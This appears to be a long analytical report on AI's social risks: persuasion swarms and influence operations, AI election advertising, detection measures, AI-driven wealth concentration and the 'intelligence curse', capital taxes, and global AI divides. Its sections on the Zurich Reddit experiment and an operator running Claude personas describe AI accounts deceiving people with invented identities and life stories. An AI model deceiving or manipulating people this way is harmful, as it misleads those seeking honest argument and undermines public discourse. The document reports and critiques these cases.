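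No one has documented a full swarm outside a simulation. UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy*, a summary from the university of one of the article's authors, called full-scale swarms "theoretical" when the article came out. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), an October paper on the risks to Africa, still treats them as plausible in the near future. It gives Mali and Ethiopia as examples of places where swarms could worsen existing political conflicts, and argues that the danger extends beyond countries with weak control over information. A government that can already organise large online campaigns could also use a swarm.

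The best-known influence operation before generative AI is a reason for caution about how much such operations achieve. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election, but just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues respond that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that relying on human staff limited how much it could post and how quickly it could learn from mistakes. AI would remove those limits, but it would not necessarily reach more people, and the Russian operation's small audience was at least as much of a problem as a shortage of posts.

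### The experiment on Reddit

An experiment on Reddit provides some evidence of what hidden AI accounts can do. For several months in 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies in the forum r/ChangeMyView without users' knowledge or consent. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

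According to Linch's article for Forethought, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), the AI accounts performed at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In an earlier OpenAI test of the same kind of task, paid raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at around the 78th percentile, but they judged how persuasive the arguments looked, not whether they changed anyone's mind.

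The researchers had not asked members for consent, and the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, using invented experiences to argue about painful subjects with people who wanted an honest argument. After a public backlash, the researchers decided not to publish.

The result is also weaker than the percentile suggests. The people who read the replies had asked strangers to change their minds, so they were unusually easy to persuade. A delta records only what one person chose to say in public that day, and no one checked whether the new opinion lasted. The researchers did not randomly assign each post to an AI or a motivated human, so the study compares accounts that had a systematic purpose with many people who may have spent two minutes on a reply. The AI also mixed arguments with false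 life stories, so no one can tell which of the two changed people's minds.

Linch finds the experiment more realistic because it was unethical, since real manipulators won't ask for consent or tell the truth either. This is a fair point about the lying, which laboratory studies rarely allow, but it does not make the forum typical of the places where most people encounter political arguments.

### What influence operations have achieved

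AI companies can detect some misuse of their systems, and several publish reports on it. OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, described five, including operations from Russia, China and Iran. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. This means that real audiences hardly picked them up. Tadepalli notes that some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

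A case that Anthropic disclosed in April 2025 looks more like an early swarm. A commercial operator had used Anthropic's model Claude to run about 100 political personas for several clients, and to decide when each should comment on, like or share posts by real people. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of genuine accounts. None of their posts went viral, but the operator seems to have wanted a steady presence more than viral posts. Anthropic could not measure whether the personas changed anyone's mind.

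These reports may understate the threat, because they cover only the operations that companies caught. An operator who runs an open model on private computers will not appear in them. Outsiders sometimes find such networks by other means. For example, Tadepalli reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts opposing American export controls and arguing that the chip maker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. He doubts that they persuaded anyone, but his only evidence is his own impression of how people react to such accounts.

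### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in the national elections of 2023 and 2024, and many commentators expected AI to disrupt them. Deepfakes appeared in Taiwan, India, Indonesia, the United States and elsewhere. But Felix Simon and Sacha Altay concluded in *Don't panic yet* that other factors largely overshadowed AI's influence on the results, above all politicians' willingness to lie and break norms.

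Two later European cases had very different outcomes. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fabricated news broadcast showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. In Romania, the little-known candidate Călin Georgescu unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024, and the Constitutional Court annulled the result after intelligence services described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok. It is unclear how much AI contributed to that campaign, but the case shows that an influence operation can disrupt an election even when it is unclear how many votes it won.

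The 2026 American midterms were the first elections with heavy spending on AI-made advertisements. Campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on them, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Over 90% of the money supported Republicans, and many of them lost.

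Campaign strategists from both parties told reporters that the AI-generated advertisements had made little difference (NHPR, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026). One Democratic strategist, Basil Smikle, thought many were too absurd to work. An advertisement by a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, for instance, showed his opponent plotting inside a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians in Greek costume. Others were meant to look real, such as a Republican committee's video in Texas that showed the Democrat James Talarico voicing comments he had never made (IBTimes UK, *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms*, 2026).

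Individual races can be cited for almost any conclusion about AI-made advertisements, because there is no way to know what would have happened without them. Talarico won even though his opponent, Ken Paxton, and Paxton's supporters released several deepfakes. Earlier in the year, Paxton had won the Republican primary after a campaign that included an AI-made advertisement showing his rival dancing with an unpopular Democrat.

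Spending on AI-made advertisements is a poor test of AI persuasion. Most of the $187 million presumably bought airtime, and an AI-made advertisement, like any other, shows voters a short video they cannot reply to. AI mainly changes the cost of production. A campaign ad maker quoted by IBTimes UK says that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000. The midterms suggest that cheap production alone wins few votes, but the large effects in experiments came from conversations, and campaigns had relatively few of those.

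Even so, 61% of Americans surveyed by the University of California, San Diego were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election, NHPR reports. The figure was 66% among Republicans and 58% among Democrats. A losing candidate could use that fear to cast doubt on a fair result, which would be another form of the liar's dividend.

### Why large effects are missing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. Simon accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments, but argues that persuading someone is easy compared with getting their attention. Tadepalli goes further and says that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. Linch guesses that AI's overall ability is somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional, and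 gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments.

Tadepalli's main evidence on the midterms is that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He argues that if AI-made advertisements had produced a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls. This is decent evidence against a late swing of several points, but weak evidence against a smaller one, which pollsters' mistakes about turnout could easily hide. The effect of any advertisements that worked in September would also have already appeared in the October polls, so it would not have caused a polling error.

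There are at least four possible reasons why nobody has found a large effect, and they lead to different expectations.

*The effects may be weak.* People outside a study are busy, committed to a side and suspicious of strangers. Field experiments on campaign contact have often found minimal effects, which is one reason Chen and colleagues discounted their video so heavily. If the effects are weak, well-run field trials will find little persuasion even among people who do talk to a chatbot, and heavier use will not increase it much.

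*Campaigns may have barely started.* Katie Harbath, a political consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns were still experimenting with AI texting. Even if every one had gone well, 35,000 conversations spread across many races would not have produced a visible swing. If low adoption is the obstacle, effects should grow as more people talk to chatbots, and appear first where campaigns use them most.

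*The effects may be too small to detect.* The hypothetical campaign at the start of this section changed its candidate's share of the vote by 0.15 points, while real polls can be off by four points. An effect that small would be undetectable in an election result but could still decide a very close race. If this explanation is right, better measurement should reveal the effect.

*Rival campaigns may cancel each other out.* Each side may win over thousands of people with no net change. If so, large effects should appear when only one side uses AI tools. But Republicans paid for over 90% of AI advertising in the midterms, and no large effect appeared. Democrats could have offset it with ordinary advertisements, but rival AI campaigns are an unlikely explanation for the lack of a large effect.

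A field trial could separate the first explanation from the second and third. A firm that texts voters could randomly assign each person who replies to either a chatbot that argues for the candidate or one that only explains how to vote. To have an 80% chance of detecting a net effect of three percentage points, the trial would need about 4,400 people in each group to answer a survey afterwards. Vector Political's 35,000 conversations would have been enough if a quarter of the people in them had answered one.

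The best explanation for the lack of a large effect so far seems to differ by method. AI-made advertisements reached a large audience and probably had the weak effects usual for advertisements. Campaign chatbots reached very few people, so the midterms hardly tested them. The influence operations that companies exposed mostly failed to attract an audience. Tadepalli is right that nothing so far resembles the mass persuasion people feared, but this evidence shows only that there has been no large effect yet.

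His argument also leaves out some ways AI could influence people. He deliberately sets aside an AI that controls what a platform recommends, and he doesn't consider assistants whose answers lean one way. Someone who asks an assistant a question is already paying attention to it, so whoever slants the answers doesn't have to overcome the difficulty of getting attention, which is what has stopped other would-be manipulators.

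### Detection, labels and identity checks

To counter swarms, Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for accounts that coordinate in statistically unlikely ways, and to submit their detection systems to public audits. This tests whether accounts are independent, so nobody has to decide whether each post is true. They also propose optional "AI shields" that would let users label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm. They expect attackers to adapt, and hope to make attacks costly and risky rather than impossible.

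False alarms limit how aggressively a platform can act against suspected swarms. Suppose 1% of accounts belong to a swarm, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of genuine accounts. Out of every 100,000 accounts, it would flag 900 fake ones and 1,980 genuine ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be genuine. Real grassroots movements are especially at risk, because their members also suddenly start posting the same message at the same time.

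Platforms may also lack a strong reason to act. Fake accounts raise the activity figures that bring in advertising money, and users often can't tell that the accounts are fake. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that app stores and advertising markets could drop platforms that fail to comply. They warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms they dislike.

Labelling AI content may not make it less persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot that disclosed that it was an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Many AI-made campaign advertisements have no label anyway. Only 27% of the 220 that researchers had identified by 11 October carried a disclaimer, and one of Paxton's videos showed its label for three seconds, according to UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*. No comprehensive federal law requires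 disclosure. About 30 states have rules on deepfakes in campaigns, but not all of them require a disclaimer.

Identity checks address a different weakness, that one operator can appear to be thousands of people. Google already verifies political advertisers and requires them to name the sponsor. Extending checks to ordinary accounts would make it much harder to fake a crowd. For example, each person could receive a credential that proves they are a unique human without revealing their name. Operators could still rent credentials from real people, and verified people could still post AI-written text. A system that recorded names would also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, who are among the people Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to target.

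Identity checks would be least effective against people who already post under their own names, such as politicians. Schroeder and colleagues point out that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information.

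## How AI could concentrate income and wealth within countries

AI could also destabilise a society by changing who receives its income, even if it doesn't change anyone's beliefs. Part of a country's income goes to workers as pay and benefits. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, which means everything productive besides labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. Most people live mainly on their pay, and a small minority owns most of the capital, so anything that shifts income from workers to capital owners tends to widen inequality.

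### When capital replaces workers

Economists often describe the split with a constant-elasticity model. Write *K* for the amount of capital, *L* for the amount of labour, *a* for the weight of capital in production, and *s* for how easily capital replaces labour. In a competitive market, the owners' share of income is:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{aK^r}{aK^r + (1-a)L^r}, \qquad r = \frac{s-1}{s}$$

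Suppose *a* is 0.4 and each worker starts with one unit of capital, so owners receive 40% of income. If capital per worker then grows to 16 units, the owners' share rises to 73% when *s* is 2 but falls to 4% when *s* is 0.5.

Trammell and Patel's December 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explains the difference with hammers. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. When capital needs workers (*s* below 1), each extra machine earns less than the last, and owners as a group get a smaller share of income. When machines can do the work themselves (*s* above 1), they stay useful however many there are.

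Wages can rise even when workers' share of income falls. In the example with *s* at 2, workers' share drops from 60% to 27%, but total output grows almost fivefold, so wages more than double. Owners' income grows nearly ninefold, so inequality widens even though everybody is better off.

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. AI might change this by removing the need for people to run machines. Until now, each additional lorry has needed another driver, but a self-driving lorry does not. If robots could also build and repair other robots, owners could keep adding capital without running short of workers. Past estimates cannot rule this out, because they are based on machines that lacked these abilities.

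### Wages close to full automation

The simple model leaves out the possibility that wages fall. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into tiny tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more of the tasks. This raises output, which pushes wages up, but it also crowds workers into the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down.

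A worker earns more than a unit of capital only while the automated share of tasks is below *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* is the number of workers. With ten units of capital per worker, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations with that much capital, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon drop by about 85%. If that is right, wages may still fall after rising through a long period of automation.

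They then simulate four paths over time:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Grow about as fast as output, at 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
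| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, the collapse leaves wages about 64% below where they started. In the two AGI scenarios, wages stay at that level while the economy grows by 18% a year. These are illustrations, not forecasts. The 5- and 20-year timelines come from a guess Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, and Korinek and Suh also assume that machines replace people as soon as they can, with no delay for laws, habits or factory construction.

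Wages recover in the last scenario because owners eventually build enough machines to make human labour scarce again. The outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. If some tasks always remain for humans, Korinek and Suh's formula implies that wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and collapse if the rate stays above 18%. Slowing automation could therefore help workers, but only if it would otherwise be very fast.

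Two additions to the model make its predictions worse for most workers. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even under business as usual, peaking after about ten years in the simulation. If workers differ in how easily AI can replace them, an ever-smaller group of superstars earns ever-higher pay while most workers' labour loses value.

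### Wealth that keeps growing

Once wages matter little, income depends on what people own. Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that the rich tend to grow richer relative to everyone else because they save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because the savings of the rich also raised wages and lowered the return on capital. Full automation would remove both of these checks on inequality.

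The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everybody has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. 42% of Americans own no shares. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in housing, and ordinary houses are not used to produce chips or robots.

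If everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a high level. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95 for income, compared with the record so far of 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. But the rich save more, and they can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. Such companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. If one family's wealth grows by 20% a year and another's by 15%, the ratio between the two fortunes after a century will be about 70 times what it was.

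Inequality would grow without limit in the sense that the richest savers and their heirs would end up with nearly everything. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive, global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent this.

In a reply that addresses both the falling labour share and the tax, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects that the argument runs together several separate matters that each affect the outcome, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. If robots last only three years, for example, owners must spend much of their income on replacements, which slows the growth of their fortunes. The prediction also depends on property rights staying secure for generations and heirs not squandering what they inherit. Trammell and Patel expect family trusts, and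 perhaps AI that enforces the founder's wishes, to prevent squandering. That is plausible, but the argument needs more such assumptions the further ahead it extends.

### Why workers might keep their share

Many economists expect a better outcome for workers, partly because technology has always created new tasks. In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Most of the shrinking jobs are badly paid, while most of the growing ones are well paid and require credentials. The total number of jobs could therefore rise while many people who lost theirs stayed out of work.

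Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering is a new occupation, but it consists of writing, reading and judging, so a machine that could do all three could also do the job. This is a good answer for a world in which AI can do everything, but until then new combinations of abilities will keep giving people work.

*Scarce human services* might protect workers for longer. As automation makes other goods cheap, people spend more of their money on whatever still needs a human, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that workers' share of income eventually recovers to about its earlier level if even some essential tasks need people, but falls to zero if none do. People might also insist on human priests and judges when machines could do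 the job, and Korinek and Suh show that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. But a country needs few judges, so the preference for humans would have to extend to much more common jobs, such as nursing and teaching.

*Competition and falling prices* could pass the gains to consumers. Trammell and Patel compare owners of capital that still depends on labour to the owners of oases in a desert. If the oasis owners all keep digging wells, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else benefits. AI companies' returns may fall in a similar way. In Korinek and Suh's model, computing power may earn very high returns at first but eventually earns no more than other capital.

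However, competition removes only a particular company's extra profits and leaves the normal return on capital as a whole. Falling prices also don't prevent the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, because wages in the model are already adjusted for prices.

### AI and differences in skill

Studies of workers suggest that AI can reduce inequality between people in the same job. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT gave 453 professionals two writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT for the second. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster and did better work, and the gap between weak and strong writers narrowed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. With it, agents solved around 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices gained far more and the best agents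 hardly at all, probably because the assistant passed on what the best agents already knew.

AI sometimes helps stronger performers more than weaker ones. In an experiment with small-business owners in Kenya, an AI adviser helped those who were already doing well and harmed those who were struggling. The owners had to judge which advice to follow, whereas the support agents received suggestions for a narrow, familiar task.

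These studies also include only people who have a job or a business. If AI lets a novice work almost as well as an expert, an employer might hire more novices because they are cheaper. But an expert with AI might do the work that novices used to do, and then the employer would need fewer novices.

### Young workers and the missing jobs

The best-known evidence that employers are hiring fewer novices came in August 2025 from Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who studied records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The gap remained when they compared jobs within the same company, so it doesn't simply reflect bad times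 for certain employers.

Critics pointed out that companies had hired too many software developers during the pandemic and that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations across the American economy was not changing unusually fast. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and ruled out average effects of more than about 1% on pay or hours.

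The studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Young people in a few occupations make up a small part of the workforce, so they could lose many opportunities without much effect on the average. The comparison within companies makes AI a plausible cause, but a company may have stopped hiring junior developers because it already had too many. All this research used data from 2025 or earlier, when AI could do much less than it can now.

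Figures on job advertisements are even harder to interpret. Allwork.Space's *New survey finds more than half of graduates are underemployed* (2025) reports that the entry-level share of software job postings fell from 43% in 2018 to 28% in 2024, but ChatGPT did not exist for most of that period.

A more recent estimate covers all white-collar work. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, calculated in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). Most of the shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

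The 1.5 million is the gap between the actual number of jobs, about 31.9 million, and the number projected from the past trend, so it includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019. Burning Glass and RAISE US name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI. Their most direct evidence for AI is that entry-level postings in industries that use it heavily were 3% to 8% below their 2021–2026 average, while entry-level postings in the economy as a whole hardly changed. That average includes the boom, so even this drop may be partly a return to normal. AI may well account for some of the gap, but the estimate doesn't show how much.

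General unemployment is still low. Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest Evidence* reports a rate of 4% in November 2026, although that month's fall came from people leaving the labour force. A hiring freeze shows up slowly in this figure, especially if discouraged graduates stop looking for work.

### The falling share of pay

American workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. This year is on track to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Corporate profits reached a record 13.2% of income, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic.

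Most of the decline happened before modern AI. Workers' share peaked at about 58% in 1970, and economists attribute its fall to causes including earlier automation, imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of a few very profitable companies. Some of the fall is due to accounting, since many partners in law firms and hedge funds now receive their earnings as business profits. Another official measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, also fell, from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*.

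The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) concludes that the latest fall in workers' share of income is no different from earlier ones. The share usually drops as the economy recovers from a recession, and it did so again after the pandemic. The drop also came from changes within industries rather than a shift towards industries that employ few people. This is good evidence that nothing unusual, from AI or otherwise, had happened to the share by 2025, when the data end. The Bureau's measure then fell by almost a point in a single quarter of 2026, although one quarter can easily mislead.

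AI could be lowering workers' share of income in two ways. First, companies may be using it to replace people or to pay them less. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis suggests, for example, that computer science graduates may still find work, but at lower salaries than they expected. Second, the boom in building AI may be producing huge profits for technology companies, which employ few people. These companies now earn about 30% of the profits of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from less than 20% before the pandemic. This would lower workers' share even if AI never replaced anybody, though new competitors could reverse the fall. AI probably explains part of the recent fall, more likely through these profits than through lost jobs, but these sources give no estimate of how much.

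Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, doubts that the fall in workers' share of income matters, because dividends and interest grew by 52% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68%. Companies kept most of their extra profits to reinvest, but those profits still belong to the shareholders and tend to make their shares more valuable. Long's figures don't count any such gain, because shareholders have not yet taken the money out.

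### When owners no longer need workers

Workers have reversed past rises in inequality by striking, voting and organising. The "intelligence curse", a term that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine popularised in a 2025 series of essays, is the argument that AI could take away their power to do this. The name refers to the "resource curse". AI could put every government in the position of one that lives on oil money, which doesn't depend on its citizens' work or taxes and so has less reason to educate them or listen to them.

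Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how this might happen. Throughout history, the rich and powerful have needed other people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Because those people could refuse to cooperate, they won concessions such as public schools and welfare. If AI and robots did the work and the fighting, the elite would have no selfish reason to keep these concessions or to add new ones such as a guaranteed income. Ordinary people would then lose both their wages and the power to demand a share of what the machines produced. Carvalho presents this as an extreme and unlikely outcome.

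The strongest part of the argument is its explanation of why the loss might last. Workers who lose income in a recession can bargain again when employers start hiring, but people whose labour nobody needs can't, and a strike by them would cost the owners nothing. An automated army would also make revolt harder.

It is weaker on why people would lose their power in the first place. Pensioners do little paid work, but they get generous benefits in most democracies because they vote. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. Laws and habits can evidently survive when a government no longer needs its citizens' labour. But these examples are only partly reassuring, because pensioners have working relatives, and Norway still needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

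Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation. Redistribution would become easier in one respect, because there would be no need to reward hard work. They also suggest that people can have power because they are able to cause destruction, as well as because they are useful. This is a poor basis for a stable society, and they admit that making it work safely would take some imagination.

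No country has automated enough work to test the intelligence curse argument. The argument implies that rights people secure now, while they still have bargaining power because employers need their work, are more likely to last than rights they have to ask for later.

### Taxes on capital

A tax on capital would take money from where the model predicts it will accumulate. The usual objection is that such a tax discourages saving. Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, describes a dilemma. Under a standard theorem, capital should not be taxed before people have decided how much to save, but once they have decided, the objection no longer applies. Governments are always somewhere in between. According to Trammell and Patel, discouraging saving would do more harm under full automation than it does today, because investment alone would drive growth.

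Owners can also move their capital abroad. If it earns 5% a year and they send all new investment to a country with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much of their capital as the higher-tax country in around a decade. If it earns 100%, this takes a year. This is why Trammell and Patel want a global tax, though they doubt that countries will agree on one. Land can't move, but natural resources, including land, earn only about 5% of global income, so taxing them would not raise enough. Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances in particular, because people seem to care less about what they leave their heirs than about their own future spending.

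Economists disagree about whether to tax AI, and the best policy may change as automation advances. Growiec and colleagues find that a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, would reduce inequality at first. The tax would later become irrelevant because, in their model, computers and robots become scarce while AI software does not, so hardware ends up earning nearly all the income. By contrast, *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) recommends subsidising AI and taxing traditional capital. In that model, AI raises the wages of manual workers relative to office workers, which narrows the gap between them. Growiec and colleagues note that taxing AI may become the better policy once office workers are at a disadvantage.

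### Public stakes and income support

A government could give everyone a share of company ownership instead of taxing owners every year. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several proposals of this kind, including state investment funds and a tax that AI companies would pay in shares. Under "universal basic capital", each person would receive a stake in companies but could not sell it. Without that restriction, people who needed money would sell their shares to the rich.

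Public stakes in companies have the advantage that their payouts grow automatically with profits. They would cost the economy little if AI disappointed and pay out a great deal if it replaced most workers. At today's profits, however, they would not replace a wage. American companies earn about $4.4 trillion a year before tax, so a fund that owned a fifth of them would have a claim on roughly $3,200 a year per adult.

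A universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, would reach people faster. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally found such payments improve well-being and do little to discourage work. No country has adopted one permanently. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, or three-quarters of those corporate profits. If AI made the economy five times larger, the same payment would cost 2% of national income. But the payment would be worth much less relative to what owners earned, so Growiec and colleagues want payments to rise with capital income.

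Others would rather keep people in work. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to spend some of the gains from AI on jobs in care, education and public services. He argues that plentiful jobs give workers the power to demand better pay, which a cash payment does not. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, has more than $500 million for training and similar programmes. Such programmes make sense if AI changes which jobs exist, but they would do little if AI could do nearly all jobs.

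Public stakes seem the best protection against that more extreme outcome, but they also depend on politics. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the payment by half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he had the authority to do it.

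## How AI could entrench inequality between countries

A government can tax AI companies or take a stake in them only if they are within its jurisdiction, and most countries have no large AI company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, found in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in a large sample of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% in China. Oxford researchers counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI.

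*AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), a summary of a United Nations Development Programme report, warns that AI could reverse the progress many poorer countries have made in catching up with richer ones over about half a century. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. Rich countries may gain more from AI because they already have the skills and infrastructure to use it. Poorer countries may also suffer more from the disruption because they can't afford to retrain people who lose their jobs.

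### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates what share of people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI, mainly from data that its own software collects. These figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and, for the latest quarter, Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026):

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
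| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI adoption between the North and the South has grown every time in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. Microsoft wrote in May that adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North, which is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3). Relative to its starting level, adoption grew 11% in the North and 9% in the South.

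Much of the gap comes from internet access. In the North, 90% of people use the internet, compared with 66% in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and the share of its internet users who use AI stayed the same, about 21% of its people would use AI and the gap would shrink by nearly half.

Microsoft's measure of AI adoption is crude. According to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe*, it counts anyone who visited one of 19 AI tools even once, and it classes the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, the two heaviest users, as part of the North. Official Chinese statistics also put adoption in China far above Microsoft's 16.4%. The averages hide larger gaps between individual countries. UNDP reports that two in three people use AI in some rich countries, compared with about 5% in many poor ones.

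Data on how much people use AI show a larger gap. The United States accounted for 21.6% of all Claude use in figures Anthropic published in September 2025. India came second, with 5.8% that November, although it has more than four times as many people of working age. Use per person was therefore well over ten times as high in the United States. Chiang's blog post on Anthropic's data, *The Geography of AI*, gives the elasticity of Claude use with respect to national income as 0.7. On average, a country with ten times the income per person therefore has about five times the use per person (10^0.7 ≈ 5), so Claude use is very unequal but less unequal than income.

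### Languages

AI models learn from text, and most languages have little of it online, so models have tended to perform better in English than in other languages. That gap has nearly closed for widely written languages. GPT-3.5 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese on a standard test of general knowledge. GPT-5 scored 85% in English and 87% in Japanese on a harder version. Microsoft thinks such improvements help to explain why the share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan in under a year.

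Progress has been slower elsewhere. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 scored about 91% in Spanish but 81% in Yoruba, so it made roughly twice as many mistakes in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak. Yoruba and Swahili are the only languages from sub-Saharan Africa in the usual 14-language test, although the region has well over a thousand languages. Some languages also cost more to use, because AI companies charge by the token. Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

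Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found that countries where most people speak languages with little online text, such as Malawi and Laos, have lower AI adoption even after adjusting for income and internet access. Outsiders can help to make AI work better in such languages. IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026) describes LINGUA Africa, a project by Microsoft and the Masakhane African Languages Hub to build datasets and models for African languages.

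### Cheap labour and exports

South Korea, Taiwan and China escaped poverty partly by employing low-paid workers to make goods for export. India and the Philippines have done something similar with office services. AI could close this route by making low wages less of an advantage. Suppose, hypothetically, that an hour of customer support costs $25 in Ohio and $6 in Manila. A company saves $19 an hour by moving the work to Manila, but if AI can do the same work for $2, the company has no reason to hire in either place.

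Schellekens names call centres and manufacturing as the "development ladders" most at risk from AI, and says Vietnam and the Philippines may lose jobs without having the money to respond. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024.

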